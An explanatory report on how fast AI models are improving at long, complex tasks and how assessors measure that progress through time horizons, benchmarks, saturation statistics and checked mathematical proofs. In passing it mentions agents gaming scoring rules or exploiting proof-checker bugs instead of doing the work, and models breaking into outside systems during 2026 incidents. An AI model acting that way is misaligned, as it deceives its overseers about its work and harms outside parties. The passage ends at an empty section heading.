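# How fast AI models are improving at complex problems, and how assessors measure it against expectations

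## What is complex problem solving in an AI model, and who measures it?

Complex problem solving in an AI model means completing tasks whose many steps depend on one another and must all go right, such as proving a theorem or tracing a fault through a large program. Since 2024, frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, have moved from short exam questions to research mathematics and software tasks that take a skilled person days. Researchers, governments and AI developers try to measure how fast models are improving, and they disagree about how the pace compares with reasonable expectations.

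Length alone does not make a problem complex. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI models can do, counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could split them up. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* likens a long task instead to debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes new faults that only someone who knows the earlier attempts can understand.

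### Why length matters

Suppose a model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, the steps are independent, and the model never repairs a mistake. It will finish a 10-step task about 90% of the time and a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99^100). *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) gives the general formulas. A model with accuracy *p* per step has a *p*^*t* chance of completing *t* steps, and its success rate falls to *s* at a length of ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. The table applies both formulas to four levels of accuracy.

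| Accuracy per step | Success over 10 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically nil | 7 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

A model whose accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.9% gains less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, but it can complete tasks ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues conclude that short tests can make progress seem to slow while the length of the tasks models can complete is growing quickly.

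The researchers also tested how closely real models follow the formula, using a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, the best of those that answered without written reasoning, fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% per step, it would still have been 86%. Accuracy fell faster than that partly because the errors were not independent. The more wrong totals the researchers planted in the record of earlier turns, the less accurate the models were on later turns. This happened with larger models too, but not with models that reasoned in writing before answering.

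The calculation's other assumption, that mistakes are never repaired, matters at least as much. If the model in the first example fixes nine out of ten of its errors before they do damage, its effective failure rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. Software is well suited to such repair because the model can detect errors when a program crashes or fails a test.

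There is some evidence that models have become better at recovering from mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Kwa and colleagues at METR, compared transcripts of failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and a later model. It found that the later model was markedly better at adapting to mistakes, while the older one tended to repeat the action that had failed. Researchers also use methods outside the model to help it recover. The method in *LEAD* (2026) breaks a long task into parts and checks each decision by looking a few steps ahead, while keeping enough of the surrounding context for the model to correct an error.

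It is harder to tell how much recovery happens within an ordinary long task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that METR's data could be explained by a constant chance of failure for every minute of work a human would need. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so a model with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. Human testers did better than this rule on long tasks. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours, where the rule predicts less than 1%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures, but noted that a mixture of stronger and weaker testers would produce the same pattern.

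In February 2026 Ord changed his mind about the models. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which every model's failure rate fell as the task went on, though less steeply than it did for humans. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the data cannot show that models recover or settle into their work, because some tasks of a given length are harder than others. If each task had its own constant failure rate, the successes at great lengths would come mostly from the easy tasks, and the overall curve would bend as if those rates had fallen. In Zhao's own experiments, asking for twice as many steps made two open reasoning models less accurate on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Longer lists in the prompt seem to account for much of that effect. The 37% is therefore better taken as an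 illustration of why small error rates matter than as a prediction for any particular model.

### What a test of an AI model consists of

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets assessors compare models. Most benchmarks are static tests, whose tasks stay the same after release. One of the best known is MMLU, a multiple-choice test from 2020 that covers history, genetics, law and many other subjects. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes how scores on such a test usually start very low, rise as models improve, and end so close to the maximum that they no longer separate the best models, a state known as saturation.

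Models can solve longer problems because of two changes in how developers build them. The earlier models most people used answered immediately, whereas a reasoning model works through intermediate steps first. OpenAI's first reasoning model was o1, which Lee dates to December 2024. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and the training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. This works best on verifiable tasks, where a computer can check the result by running the code or comparing the final number. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, attributes the gains in coding and mathematics to this kind of training. The method is hard to apply to tasks such as choosing a new research direction, where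 success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm.

Test designers favour verifiable tasks too, because automatic scoring is cheap and leaves little to argue about. Ord pointed out in 2025 that every task in METR's suite was verifiable. Training and testing therefore both lean towards such tasks, and benchmark results may be less informative about work that nobody can score automatically.

A reasoning model's score also depends on how much computing it uses to answer, so a score describes the model at a particular level of computing. A model can use more by reasoning at greater length, or by making several attempts and choosing among them. When Sinha and colleagues asked for many steps of the running-total task in a single answer, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps without written reasoning, while R1, the reasoning model built from it, could carry out more than 100.

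The other change was to let models act. An agent is a model run in a loop with tools. It takes an action, such as editing a file, receives the result, and continues. The surrounding software, which developers call a scaffold, determines what tools and information the model has. Elicitation is the assessors' term for trying to bring out a model's best performance through the choice of prompts, tools and computing budget. METR staff start with a small set of practice tasks, which they use to pick a scaffold and remove spurious failures. They then run the agent six times on each task in a larger, separate set. Afterwards they check whether its budget was large enough, and whether any run got its score by exploiting the scoring rule without doing the task. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

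Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. It can also distort comparisons over time, because if a new model is tested with a better scaffold than an older one, part of the measured improvement comes from the scaffold.

### Who does the measuring

METR is best known for the time horizon, which measures a model's ability by the length of task, in human working time, that it is predicted to complete half the time. METR also published an independent assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026. Its public figures do not cover every leading model, because its staff cannot test them all. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

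The UK and US governments each have a body that tests AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and describes itself as the first state-backed organisation devoted to making advanced AI safe and beneficial. Its American counterpart was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The federal government has adopted "super intelligence" as its term for artificial intelligence (Terrill, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, 2026), so the new name does not reflect a finding about any model. The two bodies sometimes test together, and in July 2026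 they published a joint *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. The American centre also works on testing methods, and in November it asked for public comment on a NIST draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability that people gain by using a model.

The developers' own evaluation teams see a model before outsiders do, often by months, and can watch how colleagues use it on real projects. They also have a commercial interest in the result. Both OpenAI and Google have released data on how their models perform on internal work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses these data to argue that the popular extrapolations from benchmarks are far too high.

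Forecasting groups predict how AI models will perform on tests but do not test the models themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute gathers predictions from experts and from people with good forecasting records. The AI Futures Project wrote AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the project has called METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AIs. This is a reason to be careful when a forecast and a measurement agree, because the forecast may be based on earlier results from the same benchmark.

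### What "faster than expected" can mean

Often the expectation is just that a past trend will continue. In a March 2025 paper, METR found that the length of tasks models could complete had been doubling about every seven months. By this standard, progress beats expectations if the doubling time gets shorter, even if nobody made a prediction.

An explicit forecast names an event, a date and a probability, such as a 30% chance that some model will pass a given test by the end of next year, and others can score it once the date has passed. Forecasters may well expect faster progress than the trend implies, so progress can run ahead of the trend and still fall short of the forecast. Something close to this happened in 2025. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated that the time horizon had doubled about every 135 days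 that year, compared with around every 210 days historically. He had also seen reasonably compelling arguments that models would reach a horizon of eight hours by August. METR put GPT-5, released that month, at only about two hours and 17 minutes.

Expectation can also refer to what a developer has planned for. Companies name capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they have said in advance that they will take further measures. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, developers have identified the automation of AI research as one capability to monitor and prepare for. By this standard, progress is too fast if the ability develops before the safeguards are ready, even if the trend has held and the forecasts were right. In October 2026, for example, AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that recent progress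 had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems.

All three meanings concern the models, but people often confuse them with a question about the tests, which is whether models improve faster than tests can register. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, asserts that progress is rapid and that measurement is getting harder, but neither claim implies that progress is ahead of expectations. Even a model that improves at a steady, predictable rate will outgrow any test whose hardest task is fixed. The tasks behind METR's original figures mostly took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so the seven-month trend alone was bound to take models beyond them.

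When a test runs short of tasks that are hard enough for the newest models, it also becomes harder to tell whether progress has sped up. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By the start of April, METR estimated that it could complete tasks of about 12 hours, twice the figure for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which had come out two months before Opus 4.6. The estimate was very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite and left little to set an upper limit. Many people took the result as a sign of acceleration, but Lee concluded that nobody could say whether the speed-up was real or a statistical artefact. METR has since added much longer tasks to its suite.

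## How much better have models become at hard problems?

The best models now score above 90% on most of the tests that looked hard in 2024. In 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, including the most famous of them.

The table shows the early and latest scores on the best-known tests. The early scores come from the announcements that introduced the tests or from early attempts at them. Most of the latest scores come from developers: OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*; Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, from November; and figures for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 that R&D World (2026) compiled in June. The score for contest mathematics comes from a dataset on Hugging Face. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI tests, published its own results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

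| Test | What it asks | Released | Best score at or near release | Latest score found | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-style contests | 15 school competition problems with whole-number answers | Yearly | 12% (GPT-4o, 2024 paper) | 96.1% (GPT-5.2, mock papers, April 2026) | Entrants typically solve about a third |
| FrontierMath | Unpublished problems, up to research level | November 2024, hardest tier (Tier 4) in 2025 | Under 2% (original set) | 97.6% on Tier 4 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | None for Tier 4; expert teams averaged 19% on easier problems in a 2025 contest |
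| GPQA Diamond | 198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science | November 2023 | 39% (GPT-4) | 96.0% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | About 70% for people with a PhD in the subject |
| Humanity's Last Exam | About 2,500 specialist questions in many subjects | January 2025 | Under 10%, without tools | 74.2% with tools (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026); 59.0% without (Claude Mythos 5, June 2026) | None measured |
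| ARC-AGI-1 | Coloured-grid puzzles | 2019 | About 20% (2020 contest) | 98.5% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 64% on average |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Harder grid puzzles | March 2025 | Under 5% | 95.0% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 60% on average |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Small games without instructions | March 2026 | Under 1% | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | People can solve every game |
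| SWE-bench Verified | 500 real software faults to repair | August 2024 | 33% (GPT-4o) | 95.5% (Claude Mythos 5, June 2026) | No success rate; programmers judged that most repairs take under an hour |
| SWE-bench Pro | Longer software repairs | September 2025 | 23% (GPT-5) | 80.3% (Claude Mythos 5, June 2026) | None measured |

Models improved on GPQA Diamond earlier than on Humanity's Last Exam. In a 2025 table from Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 86.4% on GPQA Diamond and 21.6% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools. Most of the rise on Humanity's Last Exam therefore happened within about a year.

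Differences of a few points between models mean little, because the same model can get different scores from different testers. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work with software tools, GPT-6 Astra scores 64.6% in OpenAI's table, 68.1% in Anthropic's and 63.3% in Google DeepMind's table for Gemini 4. OpenAI also reports the highest score at any level of reasoning effort, which is closer to a best case than to ordinary use. Safeguards can lower a score. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran Humanity's Last Exam on Claude Fable 5, the model refused 9% of the questions and scored 53%, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. If the refusals counted as wrong answers, the model got about 58% of the questions it answered right.

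OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, as the software company Vellum points out. That cannot account for most of the rise in scores, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached 87.8% on the same tier.

### What the problems look like

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is for strong school students. In the first problem of one 2025 paper, students must find the sum of all bases *b* above 9 in which the numeral 17 divides the numeral 97. These numerals mean *b* + 7 and 9*b* + 7. Since 9*b* + 7 equals 9(*b* + 7) − 56, *b* + 7 must divide 56. Because *b* is above 9, *b* + 7 can only be 28 or 56, so *b* is 21 or 49, and the answer is 70. Later problems are harder, but they too are marked only on the final number.

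FrontierMath problems also have a single answer that a computer can check, but the mathematics is far more advanced. In one published example, the solver must construct a polynomial *p* of degree 19 for which the curve *p*(*x*) = *p*(*y*) breaks into at least three pieces, not all of them straight lines. The polynomial must also meet several other conditions, and the answer is the value of *p*(19). A mathematician who knows that a family called the Chebyshev polynomials behaves this way can find the right one and calculate the value. The answer has 25 digits, so it is practically impossible to guess.

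On GPQA Diamond, by contrast, guessing scores 25%, so GPT-4's early 39% was not far above chance. The benchmark's creators ask people not to post its questions online, so here is an invented one of the same type. Two spectral lines near 500 nanometres lie 0.01 nanometres apart. Which lifetime of the excited state would blur them together: 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹³ seconds? The solver has to know that shorter-lived states produce wider lines, and convert the gap into a frequency difference of about 12 gigahertz. Only the shortest lifetime, 10⁻¹³ seconds, gives a line wider than that.

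Humanity's Last Exam depends more on narrow expertise. One public question is how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

In each SWE-bench Verified task, an AI model must repair a real program using a user's report of a fault. In one task, a function in Astropy, a software library for astronomers, wrongly identified which outputs of a nested model depended on which inputs. The repair changes one line so that the code copies values it has already calculated into part of a matrix, instead of filling that part with ones. The grader then runs tests that the AI model has not seen. Some failed before the repair and must now pass, and the rest must still pass. AI developers increasingly report results on harder coding tests instead, such as FrontierSWE and FrontierCode. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 69.9% on FrontierSWE and 49.1% on FrontierCode.

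The ARC-AGI tests require almost no prior knowledge. The first two versions show a few pairs of grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. ARC Prize describes how GPT-6 Astra, when allowed to write code, handled a maze with guards and moving patrols. The model began with a program for finding its way, added rules for combat, modelled the patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen.

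Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend on whether a player finishes and how few actions they need. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. In its best set-up, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI systems even after the systems could finish the games.

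### Open problems in mathematics

Unlike test questions, open problems have no answer key, so somebody has to check the solutions. For many of the 2026 results, the checking relied on Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel accepts a Lean proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the assumptions and earlier results.

The International Mathematical Olympiad falls between a test and research, because contestants must write full proofs for six new problems. In 2025 the best AI systems solved five of the six. In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. NDTV reported that seven of the 666 human contestants also earned perfect scores.

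**The unit distance conjecture.** In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026 by showing that some arrangements exceed Erdős's limit by a fixed power of *n*. The Decoder reported at the time that nine outside mathematicians had verified the argument. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) treats it as the first somewhat famous problem that a language model resolved.

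**The Jacobian conjecture** concerned maps that move points around by polynomial formulas. It held that other polynomials can always undo such a map if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere. By July 2026, a counterexample from work with Claude Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. Anyone can check such an example by calculating the determinant and finding two points that land in the same place. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that verification is extremely quick, but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the counterexample.

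In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. The problem asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down after a smooth start. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported that hours before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster had posted about progress he and Levent Alpöge had made by building on a programme of the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

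OpenAI's paper has 166 pages, and the company verified the proof in Lean in 17 hours. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to translate it into Lean, assuming a page of research takes 20 times as much work as a page of a textbook. However, the Lean proof may not match the written one. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which found that it does not. The Lean check is therefore evidence for the theorem, but not for the written proof.

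**Matrix multiplication.** Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices by the schoolbook method takes about *n*³ operations. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A large matrix can be split into four blocks, and each block into four more, so the saving compounds and the exponent falls from 3 to about 2.81. Later work brought the exponent to just above 2.37, according to *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Faisal, 2026). Many researchers hoped it would reach 2.

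In October 2026 an internal OpenAI model produced a matrix multiplication method with exponent 9/4, or 2.25. On 24 November OpenAI followed it with a 111-page proof that no method can do better. The proof refutes the conjecture that multiplying matrices takes hardly longer than writing down their entries (described in Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). For matrices with 10,000 rows, *n*^2.25 is a thousand times smaller than *n*³ but only about three times smaller than *n*^2.37. These formulas leave out constant factors, so they do not show how fast a practical program would run.

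People contributed mainly after the discovery. Rafael Pass published an independent proof of the October result, and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4* (Shpilka, 2026) works out an explicit algorithm. For the November result, *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an outside rebuild of the Lean proof, in which two separate checking programs accepted all 95,910 declarations.

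### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from a well-understood family, lie on a single line. These zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread out, so the Riemann hypothesis puts a tight limit on the error in the standard estimate of how many primes there are up to a given number. There are about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

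On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for a related family of functions. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper. According to Torres, Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

Eight days earlier Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had posted four questions to ask of any proof that an AI system writes in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four within a day:

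- *Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean?* The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where specialists had vetted it.
- *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it and got the same output.
- *Does it prove that statement?* Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
- *Does it exploit a bug in Lean?* Several checkers, by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

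Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and that some people wondered whether an agent might use such a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner, who wrote one of the two verified checkers, has not seen an agent try this without being asked.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran a separate check and reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of the proof about 76,000 lines long, which six kernels also accepted.

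Alpöge did much to direct the work. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises an account in which he began with an easier setting, then steered the search to another where he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. Torres cites a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts these months of expert guidance with a batch of results OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. Quanta counted 377 results in that batch, while Williams puts the number at 706.

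Mathematicians still have to work out why the proof succeeds. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of AI models, but in the version of 22 November the central inequality depends on thirteen hypotheses that the guide does not prove outright. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, and a year earlier than planned, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Within about eight hours, readers had used AI models to find problems in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that Masullo considers the draft far from ready.

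### A large program in 11 days

In software, the nearest equivalent to these proofs is the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described how one engineer, supervising Claude, translated about 535,000 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. That is nearly 50,000 lines a day, far more than one person could write or read closely.

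Porting a program suits AI agents unusually well because the old program defines what the new one must do. Rebuilding a program without its original code is harder. Epoch AI and METR's MirrorCode benchmark gives models up to several weeks to do this with real programs, some tens of thousands of lines long. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best model had scored 56% by July.

### What produced the gains

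Developers publish few details of their training, so most explanations rest on their own brief statements. Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks gets much of the credit for gains in coding and mathematics, but pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, has improved too. In December 2025 OpenAI's Aidan Clark told Fortune (2025) that the company had made improvements across the board for GPT-5.2, including in pretraining, but he would not name the methods. A month earlier, Google's researchers had credited both stages for Gemini 3 Pro, which surprised some people in the field, who believed that pretraining could bring little further improvement. OpenAI likewise credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment for GPT-6 Astra.

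The effect of computing at answer time is easier to see, because testers can vary it while keeping the model the same. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. The total cost fell from about $38,000 to $26,000, perhaps because Astra planned better and needed fewer moves. But more reasoning did not always raise the score, since Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning effort set to none, higher than at low effort.

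What the model could remember affected its score more. The standard set-up carries forward only the notes that the model writes. In the alternative, OpenAI's own software preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. Astra scored at least 96.7% in this set-up at every level of effort, and 99.9% at best. Before Astra, the leading scores were 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. ARC Prize only now plans to report both set-ups routinely, so Astra's 62.7% in the standard set-up is probably the fairer comparison with these earlier scores.

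Repeated attempts and teams of agents also raise scores. On SRE-Bench, where models must work out the logic of a program without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before it, solved 68.7% within four. That is fewer than Astra solved in one, which suggests that most of the gain on this test came from the model itself. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as a team.

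### Were the results oversold?

In September 2026, Timnit Gebru and Emily M. Bender argued in *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* that AI companies had exaggerated a run of achievements and that the press had repeated the companies' language. They wrote that the mathematical results turned out to be less novel than they had seemed once specialists looked closely. They described the summer's hacking incidents, in which companies' models broke into outside systems, as essentially security failures, and argued that talk of "runaway models" shifts blame from the companies to their products.

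The article came out before the matrix multiplication and Riemann proofs, which make the charge about novelty much harder to defend. Nobody had proved either theorem before, and outsiders with no stake in the companies could run the proof checks themselves. The objection is stronger when applied to the existing ideas the proofs build on. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who told Quanta that the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. A proof checker cannot measure how much of an argument is new or identify who had the ideas in it. Nor can it show how many other problems a company tried and failed to solve, so a list of solved problems is weak evidence of a model's success rate.

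Gebru and Bender's point about responsibility does not depend on the mathematics. The proofs also do not show how far the ability extends. Williams suggests that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

### Tests where progress was slow

The Remote Labor Index is a useful check on that possibility because it consists of freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video. When it came out in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of them to an acceptable standard. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 17.9% in 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% that November. Progress is no longer slow, though the best model still fails on most of the projects.

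Scores on Humanity's Last Exam also seemed to stall for a time. With tools, Claude Mythos Preview scored 64.7% in the spring of 2026, Claude Mythos 5 scored 64.5% in June, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored about 65% in September. Claude Fable 5.2 then reached 74.2%, so half a year of flat scores on one test was a poor predictor of the next result.

Models still score low on some tests. In Google DeepMind's table for Gemini 4, the leading model scores 9.6% on SWE-sweep, a coding test. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 3.6% on it, even though it scores 62.3% on FrontierSWE. In July, Epoch AI also found little evidence that models learn from experience when they play the same board game repeatedly.

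## Why do fixed tests stop telling strong models apart?

Many fixed tests stop telling the best models apart within a few years, partly because scores crowd together near the top. Faulty questions, leaked answers, cheating and differences in how testers run a model also change scores, often by more than the gap between two leading models.

### Saturation

GPQA Diamond, the science test on which the best models score about 96%, has 198 questions. Suppose that on a test of 200 questions, one model gets 190 right (95%) and another gets 194 right (97%). These questions are a sample of many that could be asked, and a different sample would have produced slightly different scores. The standard error measures how much a score typically varies from one sample to another. For a score *s* on *n* questions, it is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), or 1.5 percentage points for the first model and 1.2 for the second.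 If the two results are independent, the standard error of the gap between them is √(1.5² + 1.2²), or about 2 points.

The gap is therefore about one standard error, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much about three times in ten. Statisticians usually call a difference significant only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors. The test would need about 740 questions to tell 95% from 97% by that rule.

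The problem gets worse as models improve. On the same 200 questions, halving the error rate from 40% to 20% raises a model's score by 20 points, or about 4.5 standard errors, which is a clear difference. Halving it from 4% to 2% raises the score by only 2 points, or about 1.2 standard errors. For long tasks, where errors accumulate, the second improvement can matter as much as the first.

Because both models took the same test, it helps to compare them question by question. Questions that both got right or both got wrong give no information about which is better. Suppose the 97% model solved everything the other solved, plus four more questions. The standard error of the gap then falls from 2 points to 1. But the models differ on only four questions, and if each were a coin toss, all four would favour the same model one time in eight, so the result would still not be significant. With six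 out of six, the chance would be one in 32. Pairing helps much less if the two models fail on different questions.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of reasoning into an index of saturation and applies it to 60 text benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models by its standard error to get a ratio *R*, then calculated exp(−*R*²). The index is 1 when the top five models tie and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. The researchers called saturation high at 0.7 or above, where the gap is less than about 0.6 standard errors. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached that level, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

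The count of saturated benchmarks depends heavily on how the index treats the number of questions. The researchers replaced that number with its square root to stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating, so a 200-question test is treated as if it had 14. If the best and fifth-best models scored 97% and 95% on such a test, the index would be 0.93 with this adjustment and 0.35 without it. The index sorts benchmarks into five bands, and when the researchers removed the adjustment as a check, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, although their ranking changed little. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

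Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though the trend was too weak to rule out chance. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula uses the standard error, which shrinks as the number of questions grows. Expert-written tests also took longer to saturate than others of similar age. The researchers gave ARC-AGI as an example, but GPT-6 Astra has since scored 95% or more on its first two versions.

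Leading models can also bunch together well below a test's ceiling, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam looked much like this in mid-2026, staying flat until Claude Fable 5.2 came out. Saturation is harder to escape because a better model has almost no room to score higher. METR's software tasks have a similar limit. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest tasks and could not set an upper bound on the model's abilities.

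### Wrong answers and broken tasks

A test's real ceiling is below 100% if some of its official answers are wrong. According to Lee, about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU contain errors, so a model that gives the right answers cannot score much above 93%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. If GPT-4.1 got no credit for the faulty questions, it answered about 96% of the sound ones correctly, and the faulty questions account for two thirds of the points it lost.

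Such errors are common. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied, counting wrong labels, ambiguous questions, unstable set-ups and leaked test data as problems. Those 40 were more saturated than the rest, but they were also 20 months older on average, so people may have had longer to find their faults.

In coding benchmarks, the fault is often in the program that grades the answer. Akhtar and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that many of the tasks models often fail in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, have grading tests that reject working repairs. Some tests are too narrow and might require, for example, a function name that the user's report never mentioned. Others are too broad and check behaviour that nobody asked the model to change.

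Claude Mythos 5's score of 95.5% on this benchmark is therefore hard to interpret. If more than about one task in 20 rejects an ordinary working fix, the model must have passed some of the faulty tasks by guessing or already knowing what the hidden tests required.

A very high score limits how many of a test's reference answers can be wrong. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, so at most about one in 40 of that tier's reference answers can be wrong, unless the model made the same mistakes. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam is only 74.2%, so faulty questions could account for anywhere from a little to most of the remaining 25.8%. Only specialists who recheck the answers can find out how much.

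### Questions the model has seen before

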